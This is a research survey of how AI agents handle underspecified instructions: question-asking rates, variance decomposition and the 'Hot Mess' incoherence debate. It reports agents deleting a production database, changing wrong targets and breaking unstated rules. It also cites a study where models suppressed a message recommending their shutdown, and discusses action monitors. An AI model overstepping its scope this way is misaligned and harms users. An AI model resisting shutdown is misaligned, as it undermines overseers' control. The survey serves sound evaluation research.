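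| Model | Full instruction | One piece removed | With questions | Two pieces removed | With questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 60.5% | 73.7% | 38.7% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 50.0% | 71.1% | 43.5% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 44.7% | 68.4% | 40.3% | 77.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 44.7% | 76.3% | 35.5% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 52.6% | 63.2% | 38.7% | 66.1% |

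These figures don't measure the effect of a typical omission, because the researchers deliberately made half of the collection outcome-critical. They also kept only tasks that the first three models could complete with the full instruction, which is why those models scored 100% with it.

When agents could ask the user questions, four of the five models did better with two pieces of information missing than with one. The two groups contain different tasks, so this does not prove that a less complete instruction helps. Pu and colleagues think the agents did better because the user had more information to give. Agents may also notice a larger gap more easily.

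Agents often inferred missing context. They completed 75% to 92% of the tasks that lacked it, compared with 31% to 49% of tasks with the other three kinds of omission. However, only about a dozen tasks lacked context.

Models differed greatly in how often they asked questions. The first three columns below give the share of attempts in Pu and colleagues' tests in which the model asked at least one question. The last column comes from *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), which ran 100 sessions per model on incomplete workplace tasks from the same simulated firm.

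| Model | MCP-Atlas | Workplace tasks | Coding tasks | Workplace tasks, *Ask Early* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% | 0% |

Pu and colleagues told their agents that the task might lack critical information and that an automatic grader would look for exact answers. Users don't usually say this, so the rates in the first three columns are probably higher than in everyday use. The lower rates in the last column fit that explanation, though those sessions may have differed in other ways. In the last column's sessions, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through its actions on average, and Sonnet 4.5 halfway through. By then an early assumption could have shaped much of the work.

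Asking frequent questions raised GPT-5.2's success rate on the coding tasks from 69% to 91%, while Sonnet 4.5 rarely asked and stayed at 79%. Both models gained 32 points on MCP-Atlas, but Sonnet 4.5 asked fewer than half as many questions.

### Acting on the wrong target

A missing detail matters more when the agent can change a live system. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident at the company PocketOS, where an agent reportedly deleted the production database and its backups while working on a task in the staging environment, a copy used for testing.

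UnderSpecBench contains 69 operations tasks, such as deleting stale branches of code or restarting a service. Each task has 32 instructions, one for each combination of four levels of clarity about the intended action, four levels of clarity about its target, and two levels of "blast radius", i.e. how far the consequences of a mistake would spread. The environment and the correct action stay the same across all 32, so differences in an agent's behaviour come from the wording or from chance. A program compares the system before and after each run. The agent crosses a boundary if it changes the wrong object or does something broader than the task required.

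Depending on the combination of model and harness, 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which the agent acted crossed a boundary. As a share of all scored runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%. The paper's abstract gives the higher range as a share of "runs", without the qualification that the agent acted, but the introduction includes it and the detailed results confirm it. With Claude Haiku 4.5 in the Claude Code harness, for example, 21.4% of all scored runs were safe successes, 27.0% crossed a boundary, and the agent did nothing relevant in the rest. Excluding the runs in which it did nothing relevant, the share that crossed a boundary is 27.0 / (21.4 + 27.0), or 55.8%.

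Which agent looks worst depends on whether the rate is calculated over all runs or only those in which the agent acted. DeepSeek-v4 crossed a boundary in 46.3% of all its runs, more than any other model, but its rate among the runs in which it acted was one of the lowest. Its overall rate was high because it acted often, in 83% of runs.

The table compares the clearest and least clear levels of each feature, averaged over the other two features. All columns after the first are shares of the runs in which the agent acted.

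| Feature of the instruction | Agent acted | Safe success | Wrong target | Scope too broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent: clear → unclear | 72.3% → 58.5% | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% | 47.3% → 66.3% |
| Target: clear → unclear | 70.9% → 59.5% | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% | 31.4% → 87.0% |
| Consequences: contained → wide | 65.5% → 64.0% | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% | 54.9% → 54.3% |

Unclear targets caused by far the most harm. Agents still acted in most of those runs, picking a plausible object from what they found in the environment, and fewer than one action in ten was safe. Vague intent caused less harm, presumably because an agent that knows the exact object can often work out what to do with it. Wider consequences had close to zero effect for all five combinations, although that comparison has only two levels and so is a weaker test than the others.

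About 32% of actions crossed a boundary even when the instruction named the target exactly. Some of those instructions left the intent unclear, and some tasks were risky for another reason. Agents exceeded the permitted scope in 59.8% of runs on deployment and traffic tasks and 77.2% on infrastructure tasks, compared with at most 37.6% on any other group of tasks. Both of these groups involve shared controls, where a change meant for one service can affect others.

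Ji and colleagues don't report running any prompt more than once. They may have done so with DeepSeek-v4, since their averages imply that it supplied about 44% of the scored runs, more than twice its even share, but they don't compare repeats. The study is therefore good evidence that agents guess, but it doesn't show whether their guesses vary between runs. An agent told to delete "the old branch" might pick a different branch each time, or it might delete the same wrong one every time, which would be the equivalent of semantic collapse in generated programs.

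### Missing goals and missing restrictions

Huang and colleagues wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks. One version was complete, and in each of the other six, the goal, the context or the restrictions were either ambiguous or missing. Five models, each run in four harnesses, attempted every version three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run succeeded only if the agent completed the original task and kept to its restrictions, including any that the instruction left out.

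| Version | Completed the task | Kept to the restrictions | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Restrictions ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Restrictions missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Without a clear goal, agents mostly failed to finish. Without the restrictions, they finished as often as they did with full instructions but broke a rule in 95% of runs, and none of the 2,880 runs finished the task without breaking one. This failure was consistent across 20 combinations of model and harness. Some of that consistency comes from the test's design, since each task supplies tools that break the rules and the agent can't read rules that aren't written down. A user who looked only at the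 finished work would see no drop in quality.

Huang and colleagues found missing information worse than ambiguous information in all three areas, whereas Pu and colleagues found vague wording worse than deleting the detail. The two studies probably mean different things by vagueness. Huang and colleagues' ambiguous versions keep a hint, such as a ban on "clearly secret" material in place of a precise rule, while Pu and colleagues' vague phrases replace the detail with wording that only sounds specific.

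Results also varied somewhat between repeated runs of the same version of a task with the same model and harness. For the six incomplete versions, agents succeeded in all three repeats in about 10% of cases, in one or two in about 21%, and in none in about 69%. Mixed results were most common with a small DeepSeek model, at 29%, and about half as common with the two GPT models. These figures cover only incomplete instructions, so they don't measure how much of the variation a complete instruction would remove. They also count different failures as the same result.

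How an agent handles gaps in its instructions depends on the harness as well as the model. Switching from the OpenClaw harness to NullClaw raised the average success of DeepSeek's larger model by 8.6 points but lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1.

### Whether agents notice the gap

An agent can only ask a useful question if it notices that something is missing. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 500 reports of real software problems, which GPT-4o shortened by removing details such as error messages. When the agents were required to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many problems from the shortened reports as from the full ones. Deepseek-v2 solved 59% as many, and Llama 3.1 70B solved 54% as many.

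In a second experiment, each agent received either a full or a shortened report and could choose whether to ask questions. The table compares a neutral prompt, which mentioned that the agent could ask, with one that described questions as critical to success. A missed gap is a shortened report that the agent asked nothing about, and a needless question is a question about a full report.

| Model | Missed gaps, neutral | Needless questions, neutral | Missed gaps, strong | Needless questions, strong |
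|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |

Only Sonnet 4 improved on both figures with the stronger prompt. Llama began to ask about nearly everything, Deepseek almost stopped asking, and Qwen never asked under either prompt. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and the study counted only questions in the first three turns. But the shortened reports lacked more technical detail than naturally vague ones usually do, which should have made the gaps easier to spot.

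Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, also found that prompting wasn't enough. Models asked about every request, or asked vague questions that didn't recover the missing information. They therefore trained a model with two rewards. The first depends on whether the model asks about ambiguous requests and answers clear ones. The second measures how much the user's reply helps, by comparing the log-probability that a fixed reference model assigns to the correct answer with and without the reply. If a reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the difference is ln 4, or about 1.39. If the question was vague, the difference would be close to zero.

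A test of whether agents ask for missing information needs clear requests as well as unclear ones, or an agent that always asked would get a perfect score. *AgentAbstain* (2026) pairs each request that lacks something with a version the agent should act on. It also cites earlier evidence that agents tend to make up missing values for their tools instead of asking for them.

### When a question is worth the interruption

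Asking has a price too. Pu and colleagues list the break in the user's concentration, the delay while the agent waits, and the loss of trust if it asks too much. They argue that an agent should ask when the information is worth more than it costs, but leave the calculation to later work. In its simplest form, assuming that the answer settles the matter, the agent should ask when

p × L > c,

where p is the probability that its best guess is wrong, L is the cost of acting on a wrong guess, and c is the cost of the question. If there is a 10% chance of deleting the wrong branch and restoring it takes an hour, the expected loss is six minutes, so a five-minute interruption is only just worthwhile. If nobody can restore the branch, L is far larger, and the agent should ask even when it is 99% sure.

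Agents do respond to c when told about it. Pu and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.5 on the incomplete MCP-Atlas tasks with different descriptions of the user, making 300 attempts per description.

| Description of the user | Questions asked | Gain in checkpoints passed |
|---|---|---|
| Busy executive, interrupt only to avoid a failure | 124 | 16.7 points |
| No description | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Working on other things but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
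| Sitting with the agent, waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |

The gains from asking more questions shrink quickly. Going from 124 questions to 186 added 6.6 points, but the next 80 added only 2.3. The model also asked more often about outcome-critical tasks than about benign ones, so its choice of when to ask wasn't random.

Agents respond less consistently to unclear intent than to an unclear target. In Ji and colleagues' tests, agents asked questions more often as the target became less clear. As the intent became less clear, the rate at which Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked questions rose from 30.2% to 63.1%, then fell to 49.6% at the vaguest level. They explain that when the target is unclear, an agent can see the candidates and ask which one the user means, but when the intent is vague, it has nothing definite to ask about.

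L had the least influence, although it should matter most when an action can't be undone. Wider consequences raised the same agent's rate of asking only from 42.0% to 47.1%, and agents in general acted almost as often as before. This suggests that the agents' behaviour depends more on the user's time, when they are told to consider it, than on the damage they might do.

An agent can also lower p without interrupting anyone. The Claude Sonnet models in Vijayvargiya and colleagues' study explored the code first and then asked only about what they couldn't find there. Sonnet 4 asked about four questions per problem and Qwen 3 Coder about six, and they obtained nearly the same amount of information. Exploring adds steps, though, and Sonnet 4 averaged 75 when it could ask questions, compared with 65 when it couldn't. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measures which types of missing information affect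 success on software tasks and uses the results to train models to ask about those.

The harness affects whether an agent that hesitates asks the user a question. OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in the company's own Codex harness but in only 10.5% in the OpenCode harness, where it more often stopped after a plan or a trial run. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier, for example by providing a tool for it. Requiring approval for every action is not a substitute for such questions. Ji and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its permission requests, and people who approve almost everything may not be reading closely.

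Questions help least with unstated restrictions, because agents seldom ask about them. Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would help by replacing the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with that agent's average result on the task with complete instructions. This raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the restrictions were missing, which suggests that agents asked questions in only about 4% of the runs with missing restrictions. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that an answer supplies everything the instruction left out.

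Another option is to check each action before the agent takes it. She and colleagues built a monitor that blocks a tool call unless what the user wrote or the agent has found supports the choice of tool, the values passed to it and the interpretation of the request. On one set of recorded agent runs, the monitor's error rate on misaligned runs was 2.1%, compared with 44.3% for a language model simply asked to judge each action. On a second set, the monitor's error rate was 18.7% and the language model's was 32.4%. The monitor also interrupted 13.0% of the runs that were going well in that set, compared with 31.2% for the language model.

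But such a monitor checks whether the same incomplete context supports an action, so it would probably allow one that breaks an unstated rule. For high-risk actions, Ji and colleagues recommend limits that the operating system enforces regardless of the agent's intent, such as blocking the deletion of a whole folder until a person confirms it. Someone still has to think of the rule, but doesn't have to repeat it in every instruction.

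## How much of an agent's variation comes from missing information

An agent that deletes a different branch of code on each run may be guessing which one the user meant. But agents also vary when their instructions are complete, so variation alone doesn't show that information was missing. To measure how much variation a missing fact causes, a researcher has to separate its effect from the effects of several other causes.

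### Other reasons why runs differ

| Cause | What happens | How a researcher can control it |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | The model picks each fragment of text at random from the likely ones | Use the same temperature throughout |
| Numerical differences | Rounding changes which fragment is most likely | Use the same hardware and number format |
| Changing environment | A tool, website or grader responds differently | Use recorded or simulated tools and reset them before each run |
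| Wording | Another phrasing of the same request leads to another result | Average over several phrasings |
| Difficulty | The agent knows what to do but only sometimes manages it | Compare each task only with other versions of itself |

Agents' results vary between runs even at temperature 0, which switches off sampling. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs of software repair tasks, using three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0. They also compared an optimistic score, which counts a task as solved if any of several runs succeeds, with a pessimistic one, which requires every run to succeed. The two scores differed by up to 24.9 points.

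Part of the remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. In a common number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives an example where such a difference changes a model's most likely next word from "eggs" to "butter". Companies process many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can affect the rounding. *Stochastic CHAOS* cites Thinking Machines Lab, which considers this a primary reason most commercial models seem unpredictable to users even without sampling.

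*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size, with the model always choosing the most likely next token. Accuracy and answer length still varied between the combinations, but much less with 32-bit numbers than with the 16-bit formats that save memory and time. Special software can make a model's output identical on every run, regardless of the batch. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) describes a correction that slows responses less, by under 4%, and brings the outputs of different number formats closer together, but doesn't guarantee that they match. Someone who reaches a model through a company's servers usually can't control the hardware, batch size, number format or software.

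For agents, *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) adds outside services and the scoring method to the list of causes. It proposes that researchers report an intraclass correlation coefficient, which for an agent tested repeatedly on many tasks is

variance between tasks / (variance between tasks + variance between runs of the same task).

Two agents can both score 50% when one has a coefficient of 1, because it always solves the same half of its tasks, and the other has a coefficient of 0, because it solves every task half of the time. The coefficient separates differences in difficulty between tasks from inconsistency, but it doesn't explain the inconsistency. An agent can fail a task half of the time because a calculation is hard or because a file name is missing.

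### Supplying the missing fact

The most direct way to find out whether a missing fact caused the variation is to supply it and keep everything else the same.

1. Write a complete instruction and a copy that leaves out one fact.
2. Run the same agent many times on both versions, each time in a fresh copy of the environment. Alternating between the versions means that any change in the servers affects both about equally.
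3. Add a third version with an irrelevant sentence in place of the fact, in case any extra text would have had the same effect.
4. Compare how much the agent's behaviour varies within each version.

Suppose an agent must choose between two targets, A and B, and scores 1 for choosing A, the correct target, and 0 for choosing B. If it chooses A with probability p, the variance of its score is p(1 − p). With an unclear instruction, the agent chooses A half the time, so the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Once the instruction names the target, the agent chooses A 95% of the time, and the variance falls to 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. Supplying the missing fact therefore reduces the variance by 0.2025. The remaining 0.0475 has some other cause, such as an occasional slip.

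Another agent might always choose B when the instruction is unclear. Its variance is then zero, although it lacks the same fact and always gets the answer wrong. To include such cases, statisticians divide the average squared error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the average score, p, and the right score, 1. Bias² is (1 − p)², and adding the variance, p(1 − p), gives 1 − p, the chance of a wrong choice.

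| | Chance of choosing A | Error | Bias² | Variance | Variance / error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear instruction, agent guesses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Unclear instruction, agent always chooses B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Clear instruction | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.95 |

For the agent that always chose B, the missing fact causes only bias and no variance. Supplying it removes almost all of the error but raises the variance from 0 to 0.0475. A researcher who measured only variance would conclude that the extra information had made this agent worse. The comparison therefore also has to include error, and measuring error requires knowing what the user wanted.

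Smaller effects take more runs to detect. Thirty runs of each version would easily reveal a change from 50% to 95%. A change from 50% to 60% on one task would take nearly 400 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level.

Choosing tasks because the agent's results varied on them can make added information seem to reduce variation when it doesn't. If an agent fails a task 10% of the time, 27% of sets of three runs will have mixed results. Suppose a researcher selects only tasks of this kind that gave mixed results, adds a useless sentence to the instructions and runs each task three more times. The share of tasks with mixed results would fall from 100% to about 27%. Rerunning the tasks with the original, incomplete instructions as a comparison avoids this mistake.

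*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in research on misbehaviour. A researcher adjusts a scenario until a model misbehaves, then removes one detail, such as a threat to replace the model. Some of the drop in misbehaviour is probably due to chance, because the researcher stopped adjusting when the rate of misbehaviour was unusually high.

Studies of generated programs come closest to the design above, because they compare the same task with and without a piece of information. In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, ambiguity roughly doubled the disagreement between GPT-4's programs, so about half of the disagreement under ambiguity was associated with the ambiguity itself. The studies of agents with incomplete instructions don't provide an equivalent figure. LHAW, for example, doesn't compare how much attempts vary under incomplete and complete instructions.

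### Consistent and inconsistent errors

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) divide error into bias and variance to study whether more capable AI systems will tend to pursue wrong goals consistently or make errors that serve no goal. Their main measure, error-incoherence (the last column of the table above), is the share of a model's total error that comes from variance. A value of 0 means the model makes the same errors every time, and 1 means all its errors are inconsistent.

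For a simple right-or-wrong choice, this share equals p, the chance of being right. Supplying the missing fact therefore raises the guessing agent's error-incoherence from 0.50 to 0.95, even though the agent then makes a tenth as many errors and varies less. Hägele and colleagues point out that a model can make fewer errors and still have higher error-incoherence. Error-incoherence describes the errors that remain, so it can't replace variance in a test of whether missing information made an agent inconsistent.

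Error-incoherence can distinguish between agents with the same average score. Suppose two agents each average 90% on ten software tests. One always passes nine tests and always fails the tenth, so its error-incoherence is 0. The other passes each test nine times out of ten, so its error-incoherence is 0.9. If the second agent failed a test, it would usually pass on a rerun, but the first agent never would.

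The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks were multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, 500 software repair tasks, and questions about a model's attitude to matters such as changes to its training objectives. The study collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the science and general knowledge questions, it used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and sampled three answers with each set, so the variance there comes from changes to the prompt as well as from sampling.

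On these questions, they asked the commercial models to give a probability for each answer. The error is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability given to the right answer. Suppose there are two options and a model gives the right one a probability of 90% half the time and 10% the other half. The average error is 1.20, of which variance contributes 0.51, so error-incoherence is 0.42. A model that always gives 50% has a lower error, 0.69, and an error-incoherence of 0. Uncertainty therefore counts as bias when a model reports it in its probabilities, and as variance when it makes the answers change. A model that reports its uncertainty would look more consistent than one that guesses, even if both lack the same fact.

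Error-incoherence was higher on questions that led to longer reasoning and on software tasks that took more actions. Those questions were also harder, so difficulty could have explained the pattern. To check this, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length, and the runs on each software task at the median number of actions. The longer runs had clearly higher error-incoherence, although average accuracy was similar in the two groups.

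This comparison rules out differences between questions as the explanation, but not differences between runs. A model might reason for longer because it has become confused on that run, in which case the length would be a symptom of the confusion. In support of this explanation, error-incoherence on science questions fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4 when the researchers gave the models a larger reasoning budget.

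The effect of model size depended on the task. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent in their errors on easy general knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function step by step. Making these models larger reduced their bias faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

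With o4-mini on the science questions, the variance of an average over E answers fell in proportion to 1/E, as theory predicts, while the bias stayed the same. An agent can rarely use this method when its actions have lasting effects, because it can't repeat an action such as deleting a branch and average the results.

These figures and the seed experiments measure different kinds of variation. Statisticians normally estimate variance by retraining a model, but Hägele and colleagues kept each model fixed and repeated the task. A habit that appears with one random seed but not another would count as bias here if the model showed it on every run. McCoy and colleagues' BERT models, for example, differed greatly in their use of the word-overlap shortcut, but testing one of them repeatedly would have shown only a consistent error.

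The tasks also had to have defined targets, such as a correct option or a set of software tests to pass, because bias has no meaning without a target. The study therefore measures inconsistency mainly on tasks whose goals the researchers considered clear, so its figures don't show the effect of missing information.

Hägele and colleagues allow for the goal itself being wrong by dividing bias into the gap between a model's average behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developers intended. They believe the second gap was not significant in their tasks. Where developers specify the objective badly, they expect this gap to dominate as models become more capable, because the other parts of the error would shrink. Likewise, greater consistency would not make an agent safer if it always deleted the same wrong branch.

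### Criticism of the measure

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects mainly to the word "incoherence", which the "Hot Mess" paper defines as a share of error but readers will understand in its ordinary sense. RobertM also argues that the experiments don't justify the paper's conclusions about future alignment problems, and that opposite results wouldn't have justified such conclusions either. A comment on RobertM's piece adds that a share of error has little to do with whether a system reasons incoherently or how effective a very capable one would be.

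The guessing agent in the table supports the objection to the word "incoherence". Its error-incoherence nearly doubles when it starts choosing the right target 95% of the time, though few people would say it had become less coherent. The February blog summary by Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) uses plain "incoherence", while the revised paper calls its measure "error-incoherence". The newer term is clearer, but the paper still describes models as "incoherent" and still predicts that future AI systems will sometimes cause industrial accidents through unpredictable behaviour. RobertM also edited the critique after a reader, David Johnston, commented on it, mostly changing the passages about how the paper reports its results.

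*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* accepts the definition for the sake of argument but says the experiments leave the conclusion open, because some of the results would also fit a plausible explanation that has nothing to do with the models tested. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main observation but argues that the total combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. The same criticism would apply to any attempt to infer missing information directly from an agent's variance. Adding a fact to the prompt may stop an agent from guessing about the target, but it won't fix a rounding difference or a slip in a long calculation.

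### Consistency on clear and unclear tasks

Some researchers now measure consistency separately from accuracy. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), for example, reports consistency alongside predictability and robustness. Two studies from 2026 examine consistency in detail, and their tasks differ in how fully they specify what the agent should do.

Yagubyan gave six models 19 office tasks and ran each task ten times at temperature 1. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so the environment could not cause differences between runs. Fifteen tasks had fairly clear instructions, such as looking up a contact or finding a free slot in a calendar. The other four were deliberately underspecified, for example "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow".

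The gap between agreement on tools (0.87) and on arguments (0.69) comes partly from how the study measures them. For the order of tools, it counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, divides by the length of the longer sequence and subtracts the result from 1. For arguments, it divides the number of identical entries by the number of distinct entries across the two calls. Suppose two runs send an email with the same recipient and subject but different text. The tool sequences agree perfectly, but the arguments score only 2/4, or 0.5, even if the two texts mean the same thing.

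Argument agreement averaged only 0.65 even on the data retrieval tasks, which had clear instructions. Such instructions don't specify how to phrase a search, but the user has no reason to care about the phrasing.

Agreement on arguments was 0.52 on the four ambiguous tasks and 0.72 on the others, while agreement on tools was 0.79 and 0.89. These two differences overlap, because arguments count as completely different whenever two runs use different tools at the same step. Yagubyan concludes that developers gain more consistency by making tasks clearer than by changing the model, but the comparison uses two different scales. The effect of ambiguity is given as 0.74 standard deviations, and the effect of model choice as 8% of the variation in argument agreement. With four ambiguous tasks out of 19, the ambiguity effect also corresponds to about 8% of the variation.

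The evidence for a difference between ambiguous and clear tasks is stronger than the evidence for a difference between models. Only the first difference was statistically significant, and comparing six models will usually produce some apparent variation by chance. But the ambiguous and clear tasks differed in more than clarity. Preparing for a day of meetings may allow more approaches than looking up a contact, even when the user specifies exactly what they want. Yagubyan didn't add the missing details and rerun the same tasks, so we can't tell from the study how much of the lower agreement came from missing information.

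About 60% of the differences between runs began in the first two tool calls. Yagubyan suggests that developers could detect most variation by checking only those calls. But the runs were short, averaging 1.9 tool calls on easy tasks and 3.0 on hard ones, so the first two calls made up most of a typical run. The 60% figure is therefore weak evidence about agents that take a hundred steps.

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, used tasks with much less room for interpretation. Four models each answered 200 HotpotQA questions ten times at temperature 0.7, for a total of 8,000 runs. Each question has a reference answer, and the agent could search ten paragraphs, two of which contained the relevant facts. If the questions are as clear as the benchmark assumes, the agent always had access to the facts it needed, and variation came mainly from sampling and the difficulty of the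 questions.

On average, agents still followed 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions per ten runs, depending on the model. Models were right 82% to 87% of the time on questions where they used at most two sequences, and 41% to 65% of the time where they used four or more. Some of this gap comes from difficulty, since hard questions lead to more searching and more mistakes. After Mehta adjusted for difficulty, the relationship remained significant for three of the four models but not for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was both consistent and correct on 68% of the questions.

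Models behaved consistently in 61 cases on the hard questions, and the scoring program marked 52 of those wrong. Mehta found that about 30% of the 52 were correct answers in a slightly different form, such as "Pasek and Paul" instead of "Pasek & Paul". That leaves about 36 consistent and truly wrong results, or roughly 60% of the 61. The failure rate is high partly because Mehta defined hard questions as those that the four models together answered correctly less than 40% of the time. With more flexible scoring, consistent results on hard questions were again more likely to be right than inconsistent ones. Even so, the 36 cases show that an agent can repeat a mistake when the question is clear, so a consistent error doesn't prove that information was missing.

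Repeating the question was more useful for deciding when to trust an agent than for correcting it. Taking the majority answer from three runs improved accuracy by only 0.1 to 2.0 points. Accepting an answer only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy to 87% or 88% for three of the models, which then answered 54% to 62% of the questions. The same rule hardly helped Gemini 3 Pro, which reached 73.4%. Mehta explains that an agent often goes wrong early in most of its runs, so the majority answer is also wrong.

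The agents in Mehta's study took only about four or five steps per question, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the finding that long runs produce mostly inconsistent errors. The proportion of consistent errors also depended on the model. They made up 61% of Claude's errors and 25% of those made by Llama 3.1 70B, which also gained the most from voting. Voting can also fail when errors are inconsistent. If an agent gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, a majority vote will be wrong more often than a single run.

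### Changing one thing at a time

Järviniemi and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, come closer to the design needed for attribution. They studied unsanctioned behaviour, meaning actions people would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message that recommends shutting the AI down. They built 11 test environments and randomly varied 12 features of each, including the AI's stated goal, any threat to replace it and the date. Because the features varied independently, they could use a statistical model to estimate each one's effect with the others held fixed. The study used 628,653 samples from 23 language models.

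The statistical model measures effects in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An increase from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds, and so does an increase from 33% to 50%, although the second is much larger in percentage points. In the example with targets A and B, supplying the missing fact changes the odds of choosing A from 1:1 to 19:1.

Järviniemi and colleagues also varied details specific to each environment. Minor changes, such as rewording the user's instructions, had practically no effect on unsanctioned behaviour, while changes relevant to the task had large effects. In one environment, the AI reviews security alerts and compiles a report, and instructions about how serious a problem must be to report made a large difference. Giving such instructions resembles supplying a missing requirement. But the study measured whether the AI misbehaved,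 not whether it completed the task, and the researchers had adjusted the environments until at least some models misbehaved, so the result may not hold for ordinary office tasks.

They also ran some combinations of features 30 times each to estimate how much of the variation any statistical model based on those features could explain. Differences between repeats of the same combination come from sampling and hardware, and they treated these as unexplainable. A statistical model that included environment-specific details explained roughly half of the remaining variation on average, though this varied widely between environments. In one environment, the 12 main features explained very little of one model's variation, probably because a random choice of documents, which the analysis didn't include, had a large effect. An experiment on missing information could have the same problem if each run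 gave the agent different files.

Even a well-controlled experiment can't always divide variation into separate shares for each cause. In the A and B example, supplying the fact removes 0.2025 of the original variance of 0.25. If nothing else varied, switching off sampling would remove all 0.25, because the agent would make the same choice every time. These reductions add up to 0.4525, which is more than the original variance. The missing fact leaves two options open and the agent chooses between them by sampling, so removing either cause removes much of the same variation.

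One solution is the Shapley value, which Järviniemi and colleagues used to divide explanatory power between two groups of features. It averages each cause's contribution over every order in which a researcher could remove the causes. Supplying the fact removes 0.2025 of the variance if done first and nothing if sampling is already off, an average of 0.101. Switching off sampling removes 0.25 if done first and 0.0475 if done second, an average of 0.149. Missing information would then account for about 40% of the variance and sampling for about 60%.

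These shares divide an overlap by convention. A developer deciding whether to add a sentence to a prompt needs to know how much the sentence would change in the agent as it normally runs, which is 0.2025. Switching off sampling would make the agent consistent, but it might then choose B every time.

The finding that rewording hardly matters doesn't apply to every model or task. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B for the opposites of words and found that its accuracy could differ by a factor of four between prompts, some of which described the task while others only gave examples. A one-line prompt gives a small model few clues about the task, whereas the environments that Järviniemi and colleagues built contained long instructions and documents. Rewording may have less effect when so much else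 indicates what to do.

To explain the differences, the researchers examined the model's attention heads, components that move information from one part of a text to another. When they translated the heads' outputs into words, some described the task itself, with words such as "opposite" and "reverse" for the task of finding opposites. On average, 73% of these task-describing heads were the same whether the prompt described the task or gave examples. Prompts that led to correct answers tended to activate these heads more strongly, and artificially strengthening the heads corrected some of the failures. In these cases the model could do the task, but the prompt's wording had only weakly indicated which task it was.

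Ambiguous prompts had a different effect. In one test, the model had to infer from examples that it should name a product's maker. One example paired Hwasong-6, a North Korean missile, with North Korea, which could be either its maker or its country. When the model was then given the Bluesmobile, a car from a film, it answered "America" instead of "Dodge". Compared with clear examples, the ambiguous one weakened the heads for naming the maker and strengthened those for naming the country.

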